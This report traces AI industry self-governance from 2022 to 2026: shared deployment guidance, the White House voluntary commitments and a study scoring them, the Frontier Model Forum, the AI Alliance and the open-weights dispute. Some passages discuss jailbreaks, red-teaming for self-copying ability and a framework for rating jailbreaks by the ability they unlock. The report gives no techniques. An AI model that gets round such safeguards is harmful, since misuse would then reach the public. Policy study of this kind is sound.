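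*Best practices for deploying language models* was published as a preliminary text that was expected to change significantly, with a promise to update it "in collaboration with the broader community over time". No deadline was set. OpenAI's website still has the June 2022 text, unrevised, and AI21 Labs' copy still describes it as preliminary. After more than four years, the promise seems to have lapsed.

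### What the three companies did next

All three companies kept rules on how customers could use their models, but they enforced them differently. In March 2023, three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped reviewing applications before launch. The companies' shared guidance had listed such reviews among its recommended measures nine months earlier, but only as one option. OpenAI said that better automated monitoring had made the change possible. That may be true, but reviewing each application by hand would also have been slow and expensive once millions of developers wanted access.

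AI21 and Cohere both began releasing weights in March 2024. Cohere's licence for its Command R model barred commercial use and required users to follow an acceptable-use policy. AI21 released the first Jamba model under a standard open-source licence, which does not restrict how people use the model. AI21 warned that this version had no safety moderation and that developers should add their own. It therefore followed the advice to document weaknesses, even though it could no longer enforce any rules.

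AI21 later wrote a code of conduct for its models. According to *Trustworthy AI for the enterprise*, a post by one of its developers, the company based the code on the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The 2022 recommendation does not seem to have been the code's main reference.

OpenAI went beyond the recommendation to publish evaluations when it released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a long "system card" that described the model's risks, the work of more than 50 outside experts who had tested it, and its remaining weaknesses. AI21 reported tests of toxicity and truthfulness for Jamba 1.5 in 2024, and Cohere published safety results for Command A in 2025. But OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The recommendation had never defined an adequate evaluation, so a company could publish very little and still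 claim to be following it.

The record on data workers is worse. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that Kenyan workers employed by Sama, a contractor, took home less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. Some described lasting distress. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could opt out of any task without penalty and had access to counselling. Sama's work for OpenAI ended in February 2022, so it did not breach the recommendation, published that June, that companies hold their vendors to "well-specified standards". But it shows that OpenAI, shortly before making that recommendation to others, had not checked conditions closely enough to know whether the opt-out worked. Cohere's and AI21's data workers have received much less scrutiny, and it is unclear whether either company met the standard.

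### The Partnership's guidance for each type of release

The Partnership on AI tried to write more detailed guidance. In December 2022 it set up a steering committee, originally to produce what *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* (2023) called "Shared Protocols". People from more than 40 institutions contributed, and the working group included employees of Anthropic, Apple, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Partnership published the result for comment on 24 October 2023, a week before the British government's summit on AI safety (Partnership on AI, 2023). Taking part did not commit the companies to anything, and the Partnership cautioned that the text did not necessarily represent their views.

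A developer using *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* first classes its model as specialised, advanced or frontier, then chooses one of four types of release. In an open release anyone can download the weights, and in a restricted release customers use the model through an API or a hosted service. The other two types are closed development inside a company and release for research. Each combination of model class and release type has its own list of practices, drawn from 22 guidelines. Most guidelines include a minimum, or "baseline", and further recommendations.

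Suppose a company plans a model far more capable than anything on the market and wants to offer it through an API. All 22 guidelines apply:

- Before research begins, the company writes a "pre-systems card" describing the data it intends to use and how it will test the model. It trains smaller versions first and looks for risks in them.
- Before release, it gives outside researchers enough access and time to test the model, and hires independent experts to attack it. It publishes the results and a list of "key ingredients", including the model's size and the computing power used, unless publication would be dangerous.
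- It tries the model with a limited group before full release. Afterwards it monitors use, reports critical incidents to regulators, and has criteria for suspending or retiring the model.
- It ensures that its data workers earn more than the local living wage.

If the same company wants to publish the weights, the Partnership offers no list of practices. It recommends that the company start with restricted access and consider an open release only after showing that its safeguards are adequate. The company would therefore have to follow the practices for restricted release first, while it could still withdraw the model.

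Developers classify their own models, which is a weakness in the guidance. In July 2024 Meta published the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model immediately and called it the first "frontier-level" open-source model. A Meta employee had sat on the working group, and Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research, had praised the guidance. Meta could argue that the Partnership's frontier class is for models that significantly advance the state of the art, while Llama 3.1 had roughly caught up with its rivals. But the Partnership tells developers to choose the higher class when in doubt, and Meta's own description of the model suggests that class.

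The Partnership on AI expanded its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in November 2024 with three checklists. The checklist for open models below the frontier divides the safety work among several organisations. Before release, the original developer filters the training data and tests whether the model can be retrained for harmful purposes. A hosting service such as Hugging Face handles complaints about the models it distributes, and a company that builds an app on the model adds filters suited to its users. The Partnership acknowledged limits to these measures, for example that licences forbidding harmful uses are hard to enforce and that users can run an open model without the step that watermarks its text.

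The other two checklists cover restricted and closed frontier models. In the restricted-release checklist, the Partnership kept the pre-systems card, outside testing and the living-wage requirement. It still provided no checklist for an open frontier release.

### What became normal, and why

Large developers now commonly follow several of the recommended practices. They publish usage policies, test models for dangerous behaviour before major releases, and usually publish a card describing the results. Those that sell access also monitor their customers and often release models to a small group of users first.

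The guidance probably caused little of this. OpenAI was already doing most of what it recommended by March 2022, and had published a model card for GPT-2 in 2019 using a format that Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues had proposed. Many of the practices also helped sales, so companies had a reason to adopt them without an agreement with their rivals. OpenAI noted that customers much preferred the models it had trained to follow instructions, and that limits meant to stop spam also helped customers control their spending. The shared texts may have helped smaller developers by collecting the practices in one place, though nobody has shown that any company adopted a practice because of them. The best example of influence from this period remains the staged release of GPT-2, which happened before large sums were at stake.

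After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, competition made companies less willing to share how they built their models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and computing power, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Fortune (2023) observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had taken closed approaches as AI became commercial. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the secrecy is for safety, an ambiguity the Partnership had worried about. Seven months after the GPT-4 report, the Partnership, whose working group included an OpenAI employee, listed most of the missing details among its baseline disclosures. The leading closed developers still rarely publish them. There is also little sign that companies issue pre-systems cards before training a model.

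The Partnership still has its guidance online but has not substantially expanded it since November 2024. It intended the checklists to inform the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its 2026 review of 13 developers' disclosures continues some of the same work. Companies that want to show they are careful now more often point to their own safety frameworks, which many of them promised governments they would write.

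OpenAI and Cohere have moved towards open release since their 2022 recommendation. In July 2026 they signed a letter supporting open-weight models, along with Google, Meta, Microsoft and more than 70 other organisations (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley’s defence of open AI models*). Cohere said the people who use the technology should control it (BetaKit, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). Most of the enforcement measures the two companies recommended in 2022 depend on the developer keeping that control.

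## 2023: the pledges to the White House and how far they were kept

The year after OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs gave their advice to other developers, companies began making promises to a government. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

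### How the companies came to sign

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress the companies' responsibility for making safe products. At the companies' request, officials then held a second meeting, on cybersecurity. No law let the administration order developers to test their models, so it asked for promises instead. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes these promises as a "bridge to government action", with an executive order in preparation and legislation to follow.

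The companies had reasons to agree. Several technology executives were already calling for regulation, as Claims Journal (2023) reported, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went beyond the pledge by supporting licences for highly capable models. Some experts and smaller competitors worried that such rules would favour the biggest companies, which could most easily afford to comply. Signing also carried little risk, since the commitments had no penalties and almost no deadlines. Biden (2023) nevertheless called them "real" and "concrete" in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*.

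The companies that signed in September were more varied: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Nvidia mainly sells chips, Palantir sells data-analysis software, and Scale AI prepares data for other companies' models. Apple joined after launching its own AI features. The White House had consulted 20 other governments, but not China's, and no Chinese developer signed. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in the same month as the first pledges, didn't sign either.

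### The eight commitments

The companies promised the following in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023):

1. Red-team new models, partly with independent experts. The tests should cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the use of tools and physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias.
2. Share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and join or set up a forum for this.
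3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from disloyal staff, and give access only to employees who need it.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws, either through new bounties, contests or prizes or by adding AI to an existing bug bounty programme.
5. Develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images, such as watermarks or data recording a file's origin, and offer tools to recognise them.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety tests.
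7. Give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and support education about the technology.

The first six pledges include actions that someone could check, at least with access to the company. The last two are so broad that almost any large technology company could cite something it was already doing as evidence of keeping them.

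Ee and O'Brien noticed two important gaps. Companies did not promise to mark AI-written text, and they did not explain how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model. A company could run every test on the list, find a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking the first commitment. Ee and O'Brien also hoped that the government's endorsement of information sharing would ease companies' worries about antitrust law. Those worries evidently persisted, since company lawyers were still discouraging such exchanges in 2026.

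### Which models the pledges covered

In July the companies limited their promises about particular models to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House named GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The commitments on testing, weights, bounties, marking and reports therefore did not apply to any model already on the market.

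Under this definition, the September group would have committed to very little. Suppose GPT-4 scores 80 on some scale of ability and a smaller company's best model scores 50. If the smaller company releases a new model that scores 65, the July definition exempts it. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which the September group signed, instead covers any model more powerful than the signing company's own "current most advanced model", so it would cover the new model.

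Neither definition covers a model that is weaker than its developer's best. If the developer of the 80-point model releases a cheap version that scores 75, it can skip the tests and the report, even though that version may reach far more people.

The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means at the time of signing, the pledges cover most large models released since then. If it means at the time of each release, they cover only models more powerful than any before them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, which would be allowed only under the second reading.

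The September text covered more models, but it also gave companies more excuses. Signatories had to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and their duties to test and share information were subject to privacy law, regulations and contracts. Some of this was sensible, since Adobe, for example, has little reason to test an image generator for the ability to copy itself. But each company would decide what was relevant. Nothing in the September documents extends this wider coverage to the first seven companies, which built most of the leading models.

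### How the companies scored

In October 2025, Wang and colleagues published the first comprehensive check, which covered all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken from a phrase in the White House text, and answered every question for every company, producing 480 scores. A company received a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two of the four researchers scored each case separately. They agreed on 363 cases, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

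OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83 per cent. It missed points for detecting insider threats, reporting its model's limitations, describing appropriate uses, empowering a trust and safety team, and helping citizens understand AI, which no company earned. Apple came last with 4 out of 30, or 13 per cent. It earned points for joining a government consortium on AI safety, describing what its models could do, and publishing research on safety and on privacy. Anthropic scored 80 per cent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. The other nine companies scored between 37 and 53 per cent.

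The average differs slightly between versions of the paper. It is 52 per cent in the abstract on the conference proceedings' website and in the one Wang and colleagues supplied to the NeurIPS conference, 54 in the abstract of the published proceedings paper, and 53 in the abstract of the revised full version. The results sections of both full texts give 53.3 per cent (256 points out of 480), which matches the table of individual scores.

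The commitments had very different averages in the revised version by Wang and colleagues:

| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's problems | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
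| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% (17% in the abstract) |

The abstract gives an average score of 17 per cent for model weights, with 11 companies scoring zero. The scores in the detailed table average 23 per cent, with ten companies at zero, because they include three points for Palantir. The researchers did not consider Palantir a developer of frontier models and gave it all three available points by default. Those points raise the total from 8 to 11 out of a possible 48. The lower average is the better one, because Palantir had no frontier model weights to protect.

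OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for securing model weights. Anthropic was the only company to disclose a programme for detecting insider threats to its models. Meta had announced plans for such a programme but gave no evidence that it had carried them out, so it received no points.

### What the scores measure

The study measures what companies disclosed, which may differ a lot from what they did. Salesforce, for instance, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but scored zero on red-teaming because it revealed too little about what they covered. It may still have done the testing it promised. The companies had agreed to publish their red-teaming and safety procedures in their reports on new models, but most of the other commitments required no disclosure. Secrecy is also easier to defend for weight security than for some other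 commitments, because a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company disclosed enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably disclose more.

The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it, so a company could also earn a point without doing much about the problem. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

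The study's scoring is too harsh on bug bounties. The White House text lets a company either set up a new scheme or add AI to an existing one, but the study has a separate question for each. Google added AI to its existing scheme and received one point out of two, as if it had kept only half its promise. Eight of the 16 companies did at least one of the two, so half of them arguably complied, but the average score was 34 per cent.

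Elsewhere the scoring is generous, because companies received points on questions that did not apply to them. Eight companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, yet each received all four points for marking such content. Amazon received one point because its model had no audio. Together with Palantir's three points for model weights, these make up 36 of the 256 points awarded, and half of Palantir's 14. If these questions are left out wherever they did not apply, the overall average falls to just under 50 per cent.

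The lack of a baseline is a bigger problem for judging whether the pledges changed anything. The researchers did not score the companies as they were before July 2023, and some of the evidence is older than the pledges. Meta earned a point for a climate partnership and another for a free course, both documented in 2022. One of Salesforce's points rests on a document from 2019. If OpenAI would already have earned 20 points in June 2023, for example, the pledges could explain at most five of its 25, and customers, other governments and OpenAI's own plans could also have contributed to those five. Wang and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended that companies report on each commitment six months after making it, partly to clarify what the companies had done differently.

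### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum did better

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four signatories launched five days after the July announcement, scored highest. They averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the September group averaged 45 per cent.

These two patterns are largely the same, because six of the first seven signatories belong to the Forum. Inflection, the exception, scored 37 per cent, below the average of the September group. Its score doesn't support the idea that signing early made a company more careful, but one company is too little evidence to decide the question, especially since Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

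Wang and colleagues gave each Forum member one point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. They inferred the sharing from the Forum's purpose and did not examine any actual exchange. Without those two questions, members average 73 per cent and other companies 42 per cent, so most of the gap remains.

The Forum is also unlikely to have caused the rest of the gap. Amazon and Meta joined only in May 2024, seven months before the study's cut-off date, and much of what earned them points came before they joined.

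Company size is a poor guide to the scores. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last, while IBM and Nvidia scored 53 and 50 per cent. Anthropic was far smaller than any of them and came second. Size probably still explains some of the difference. Large companies may publish more because they can afford to write long technical reports and because journalists and officials press them for answers.

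The scores fit better with each company's type of business. Forum members develop general-purpose models, which the White House had in mind when it wrote the commitments. A developer that already publishes a technical report with each model will earn many of the seven points for public reports without extra work. Salesforce and Adobe mostly build AI into other products and have less reason to write about dangerous capabilities. Wang and colleagues suspected that the commitments better suited the first group's business practices. They recommended that future pledges set different duties for different kinds of company.

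### The accounts after one year

On the first anniversary of the pledges, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing, rewards for reporting flaws, and public reports. The later study's findings were mostly similar, though the companies scored higher for public reports than for red-teaming.

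Eight companies have also published their own accounts of how they met the commitments, and some of their claims are weak. Meta counted the material it publishes about its models as information sharing, although it had promised to work towards sharing information specifically with companies and governments. Salesforce cited a bug bounty programme without saying whether the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic's account is easier to check because its web page lists each commitment next to the action the company took, though Anthropic chose which actions to count.

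Independent critics judged the companies more harshly. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed developers' safety practices for AI Lab Watch, judged that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments explicitly mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be an early sign of self-copying. That test is reasonable but only partly covers what the commitments mention.

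Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with the models themselves. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks here because, they said, it had expanded the bounty to include such problems. A later improvement does not explain the disagreement, since their evidence was a 2023 announcement by OpenAI and Stein-Perlman was describing the programme in July 2024. OpenAI may therefore not have deserved both points.

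The Washington Post reported that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in one week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. None of this clearly broke the commitment, because the companies had not promised a minimum amount of testing or agreed to wait for the results. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights advocacy group, complained to Transformer that outsiders couldn't see what companies tested for or what they found.

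Others still thought the pledges were a useful first step, because officials could obtain them faster than legislation and see how possible rules worked in practice. Amazon's Shannon Kellogg called them a foundation for the company's work with policymakers. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, accepted voluntary testing for a time but wanted outside assessments "with teeth" eventually.

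### What the pledges changed

Bug bounties are the most plausible case of the pledges changing what companies did, because the promise was specific and the timing fits. In October 2023, three months after signing, Google extended its bug bounty program to cover attacks on generative AI, and Microsoft launched a bounty for its AI products. Inflection ran a small pilot. In 2024 Anthropic began rewarding people who found universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects.

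OpenAI had started its own bounty in April 2023, so the idea was already spreading, and the British government was also pressing companies about safety that October. The signatories partly kept the commitment. Stein-Perlman found that Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks or attempts to get help with misuse, and eight signatories had shown no qualifying bounty by the end of 2024.

The pledges probably did less for outside red-teaming. Many AI companies already red-teamed their systems, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), and OpenAI had brought in outside experts to test GPT-4. In September 2023 OpenAI set up a standing network of outside testers, which may have made the practice more regular. Eight companies earned the study's point for external red-teaming. For four of them, Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI, the only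 evidence was that they took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public contest at a hacker conference in August 2023. The White House had announced the contest in May, before anyone signed the commitments. The contest was also just one weekend of attacks by volunteers, much less than the detailed testing programme the companies promised for every major release.

By the end of 2024, most signatories whose AI produced images or audio marked them with a watermark or a record of origin, though Apple had only announced that it intended to label images. Google launched its watermark, SynthID, at the end of August 2023. That was five weeks after the pledge, too short a time to develop such a system, so the work must have begun earlier. Microsoft and Adobe had also been developing a shared standard for recording a file's origin for several years. The commitment, which did not cover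 AI-written text, may have persuaded some companies to adopt these tools sooner.

The other commitments show less sign of change. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, test their models. They signed these agreements in August 2024, 13 months after the pledges. By then the government had created an office able to do the testing, and this seems a likelier cause of the agreements than the pledges. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies improved their protection of model weights, because the White House set up no system for checking any of the commitments.

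The companies intended the pledges to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" came into force. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 but did not cancel the commitments, and Congress has not passed a law to replace them. The text does not specify whose regulations would count, so a company could argue that the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to test and secure them, has already ended the commitments.

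## 2023 to 2026: the Frontier Model Forum, the AI Alliance and the dispute over open models

Companies promised at the White House to set up or join a forum for sharing safety information. Five days later, on 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Meta had made the same promise but was not a founder. That December, it started the AI Alliance with IBM to promote open development. Nvidia led a third group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, in July 2026. Disagreement over whether to publish model weights helped keep these groups separate, though they also did different work.

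### Who belongs to the Forum and who runs it

In a joint statement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the four founders said they wanted to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with officials and researchers, and support the use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change. The last aim no longer appears in the Forum's *Our mission*, which lists three mandates: best practices and standards, the science of safety, and information sharing. The Forum now concentrates on severe risks to the public, mainly from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks.

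The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets the conditions for joining. A company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, acknowledge their risks publicly, publish guidelines for reducing those risks, and support outside evaluations. It must also have a safety review that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a model's deployment. This is the most demanding condition, but a company can meet it with a review that has never delayed a deployment. New members also commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. The published criteria include no checks after a company joins and no procedure for expelling a member.

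In 2023 the Forum's founders defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this would exclude every model on the market. The Forum now counts any general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all models that have been widely available for at least a year. If the best of those older models scores 70 on a test and today's leader scores 90, a company whose model scores 75 can still qualify.

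The Forum chose this looser definition to bring in more companies, but only Amazon and Meta have joined since the founding, both in May 2024. Neither Musk's SpaceXAI nor any Chinese developer is a member, and it isn't publicly known whether any of them applied.

The Forum is a non-profit business association funded by its members' fees. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025, the latter an average of $500,000 per member. Each company has one seat on the board, and most of the six representatives work in policy or public affairs. The Partnership on AI, by contrast, gave outsiders half its board seats. Companies may discuss their weaknesses more freely without outsiders present, but the Forum then has nobody independent on its board to vouch for what it achieves.

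The Forum has a policy against lobbying. On launch day, Confino (2023) asked whether the companies might still end up shaping their own rules, and one interviewee replied that policymakers were responsible for preventing that. The question arose again in June 2026, when Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified before a congressional subcommittee. He said he would not advocate specific measures (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole, 2026). He then urged policymakers to build on existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones, to clarify antitrust and export rules, and to address unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs without permission. These recommendations may be sound, but they would also benefit the Forum's members.

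The founders made several promises that an outsider can check:

| Promise of July 2023 | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Identify best practices | 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026 | Kept |
| Develop a public library of tests for frontier models | Some new tests, but no library among the Forum's publications | Partly kept |
| Set up an advisory board with varied backgrounds "over the coming months" | No such board in the Forum's account of its governance or in its annual report | Apparently lapsed |
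| Support AI projects on problems such as climate change and cancer | No longer among the Forum's mandates | Lapsed |

The $12 million AI Safety Fund, which the Forum now manages, paid for the new tests. It has awarded more than $9 million, some of it for a 322-question test of how well models troubleshoot experiments on viruses.

### What the Forum has published

The Frontier Model Forum published only one brief in 2023, on the meaning of red-teaming. Its *Publications* shows seven briefs in 2024 and a steadier output of briefs and longer reports since then. They cover biological and cyber risks, the security of models and AI agents, and the design of safety frameworks, in which companies describe how they test for severe risks and respond to them.

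The work on biology shows how specific this guidance is. Experts from inside and outside the companies met every two months, and the Forum turned their discussions into three briefs. One sorts safety tests by method and by the area of biology they cover. Another addresses the risk that publishing a detailed account of what a model can do with a virus might help an attacker. It divides test information into what companies can make public, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep to themselves. The third, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), describes an emerging consensus on how capable a model must be in biology before it may need further assessment or stronger safeguards.

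The Frontier Model Forum published a security brief in July 2024 on how its members were already protecting their models. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Forum's first report on applying safety frameworks to one type of risk, deals partly with how to tell which safeguards are sufficient against cyberattacks. None of the 23 titles concerns whether or when to publish model weights, which is probably the question the Forum's members disagree on most.

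The Forum's most practical product is recent. In November 2026 it released a preliminary method for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* lists four things to score:

- how much ability the jailbreak unlocks
- how wide a range of tasks it works for
- how easily an attacker can use it
- how easily someone could discover it

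Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared the method for grading jailbreaks to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. Suppose a company learns of two jailbreaks in the same week. One takes an expert hours of prompting and produces a slightly better phishing email. The other is a paragraph anyone can paste in to make the model write working attacks on unpatched software. Engineers should obviously fix the second one first, but real cases are less clear, and two companies might rank the same pair differently.

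The Forum plans to check whether different assessors give similar ratings and is taking public comments until 21 December. Representatives of five members praised the method in the announcement, but none promised to use it. Meta was the only member without a statement.

The Forum was not the only source of the idea. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was already drafting a score with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, using almost the same four measures. The Forum may have helped by bringing in OpenAI and by placing the method under an organization that doesn't belong to one competitor.

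### Did any member change its practice?

No member appears to have publicly credited a Forum brief with a change in how it tests or releases its models. Many of the briefs describe what members already do, so they are unlikely to require much change. They may still help a company writing its first tests, or an official who wants to know which practices are normal.

The Forum says in its annual report that it played a key role in pioneering safety frameworks, but two of its members published theirs before the Forum released its first brief on what such a framework should contain. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. The Forum's brief came out in November 2024.

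The Forum is more likely to have influenced Meta and Amazon, which both published frameworks in February 2025, after they had joined and after that brief. But the Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) points out that Meta had already promised at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set risk thresholds. That promise is the likelier reason Meta published a framework, though the Forum's discussions could have affected its contents.

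A member company could easily provide better evidence by publishing the biological threshold it used before the May 2025 brief and the one it used afterwards, and explaining the difference. Until one does, the Forum's written guidance fulfils a promise but has no demonstrated effect on members' conduct. Evidence of changed conduct is more likely to come from the agreement to share information about threats, which members signed in March 2025.

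### The AI Alliance and the case for openness

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 other organisations. Its founding members and collaborators included the chipmakers AMD and Intel, Hugging Face, Stability AI, NASA, the physics laboratory CERN, the Cleveland Clinic and many universities. *Champion for Openness* listed 57 founding members and described plans for tools and programmes to support open development. Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia were all missing.

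The Alliance has mostly produced things for developers to use. In 2024, for example, some of its members released SemiKong, an open model for the semiconductor industry. The Alliance has also run a project to collect training data with a known origin and licence. Such work may improve open models, but it doesn't commit Meta or anyone else to more testing before a release.

Supporters of open models base their case partly on safety. When a developer publishes a model's weights, outside researchers can examine the model without asking permission and run experiments that the developer might not allow on its own service. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* makes this argument and adds that outside scrutiny should improve methods for evaluating risk in general. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) extends the argument to defence against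 hackers, where open-source software is already widely used.

They also argue that openness spreads power. A university or a small country can adapt an open model to its own needs, and the developer can't later raise the price or cut off access. If only a few companies control the best models, everyone else depends on their decisions. Meta has obvious commercial reasons to like this argument, since free models weaken rivals that sell access to theirs, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

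### Why a release cannot be undone

The main objection to open models is that nobody can recall weights after publishing them. Suppose a company learns a month after release that its model gives working instructions for attacking water plants. If customers use the model through the company's servers, engineers can block those requests the same afternoon. If people have downloaded the weights, the company can publish a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one. Wrongly withholding a harmless model is easier to correct, because the company can release it later.

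The comparison with open-source software is therefore weaker than it looks. Old copies of faulty software also remain in use, but the people running them usually want the repair because the fault harms them, while someone using a model to attack a water plant doesn't want the model fixed. Engineers can also find a faulty line by reading source code, but nobody can yet read a model's billions of weights that way.

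The danger of releasing an open model depends on what attackers can already get. If an equally capable open model exists, another one probably adds little danger, but the first to provide a dangerous ability could add a great deal. Someone can therefore support openness for most models and oppose it for a few.

Keeping weights private isn't a complete defence either. Meserole warned Congress that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the resulting model once its makers release it openly. This complaint is about models copied without permission, not companies that openly release their own work, so Meta can agree with it as easily as Anthropic can.

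### How far the two groups were rivals

Journalists presented the AI Alliance as a challenge to the leading developers, as in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, 2023). *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* (Lazzaro, 2023) described an industry split into camps over openness. The Alliance and the Frontier Model Forum were rivals in the public argument about openness. Officials considering limits on model weights would hear from the Forum, whose founders mostly sold access to closed models, and from the Alliance, which existed to promote open ones.

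The Forum and the Alliance competed much less in their daily work. The Forum wrote about weapons and cyberattacks for a few frontier companies, while the Alliance built tools for a large and varied membership. A hospital or a university could not have qualified for the Forum. The Alliance's launch list included the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, an industry group that develops tests for AI systems. The Forum's founders had promised in July to look for ways to work with both organizations.

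The division became less clear when Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. To join, Meta had to show a record of building safety measures into its development process, but it did not have to stop publishing weights. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said joining would continue the company's work towards a "safer and open AI ecosystem".

Meta's position has since moved closer to that of the closed developers. In its first framework, in February 2025, Meta acknowledged that some models may be too dangerous to release. The Center for AI Policy called this a refreshing concession after Meta's publicity for open-source AI. That July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The second version of the framework lists open release as one of five options, alongside internal use, limited deployment,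 controlled deployment and closed release.

A company that takes this approach decides how open to be for each model separately. Meta still promises to publish weights where its framework allows and still campaigns for open models. It can consistently belong to both groups, but the Forum can't easily recommend limits on open release without losing Meta's agreement.

The Forum's members have other disagreements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, half its membership, are planning a separate standards body, SAFA, over the objections of Meta and Nvidia. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three intended to go ahead without government oversight.

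### The Open Secure AI Alliance

By 2026, Nvidia had become the most prominent corporate supporter of open models. In March it enlisted several AI developers to build open frontier models together, as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia expands open AI model portfolio and enlists partners for frontier development* (2026) reported. On 27 July it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open models and tools for defending against cyberattacks. w.media's *Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) named Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Palantir and the Linux Foundation among the founders. Reports of the number of founders range from about two dozen to 44.

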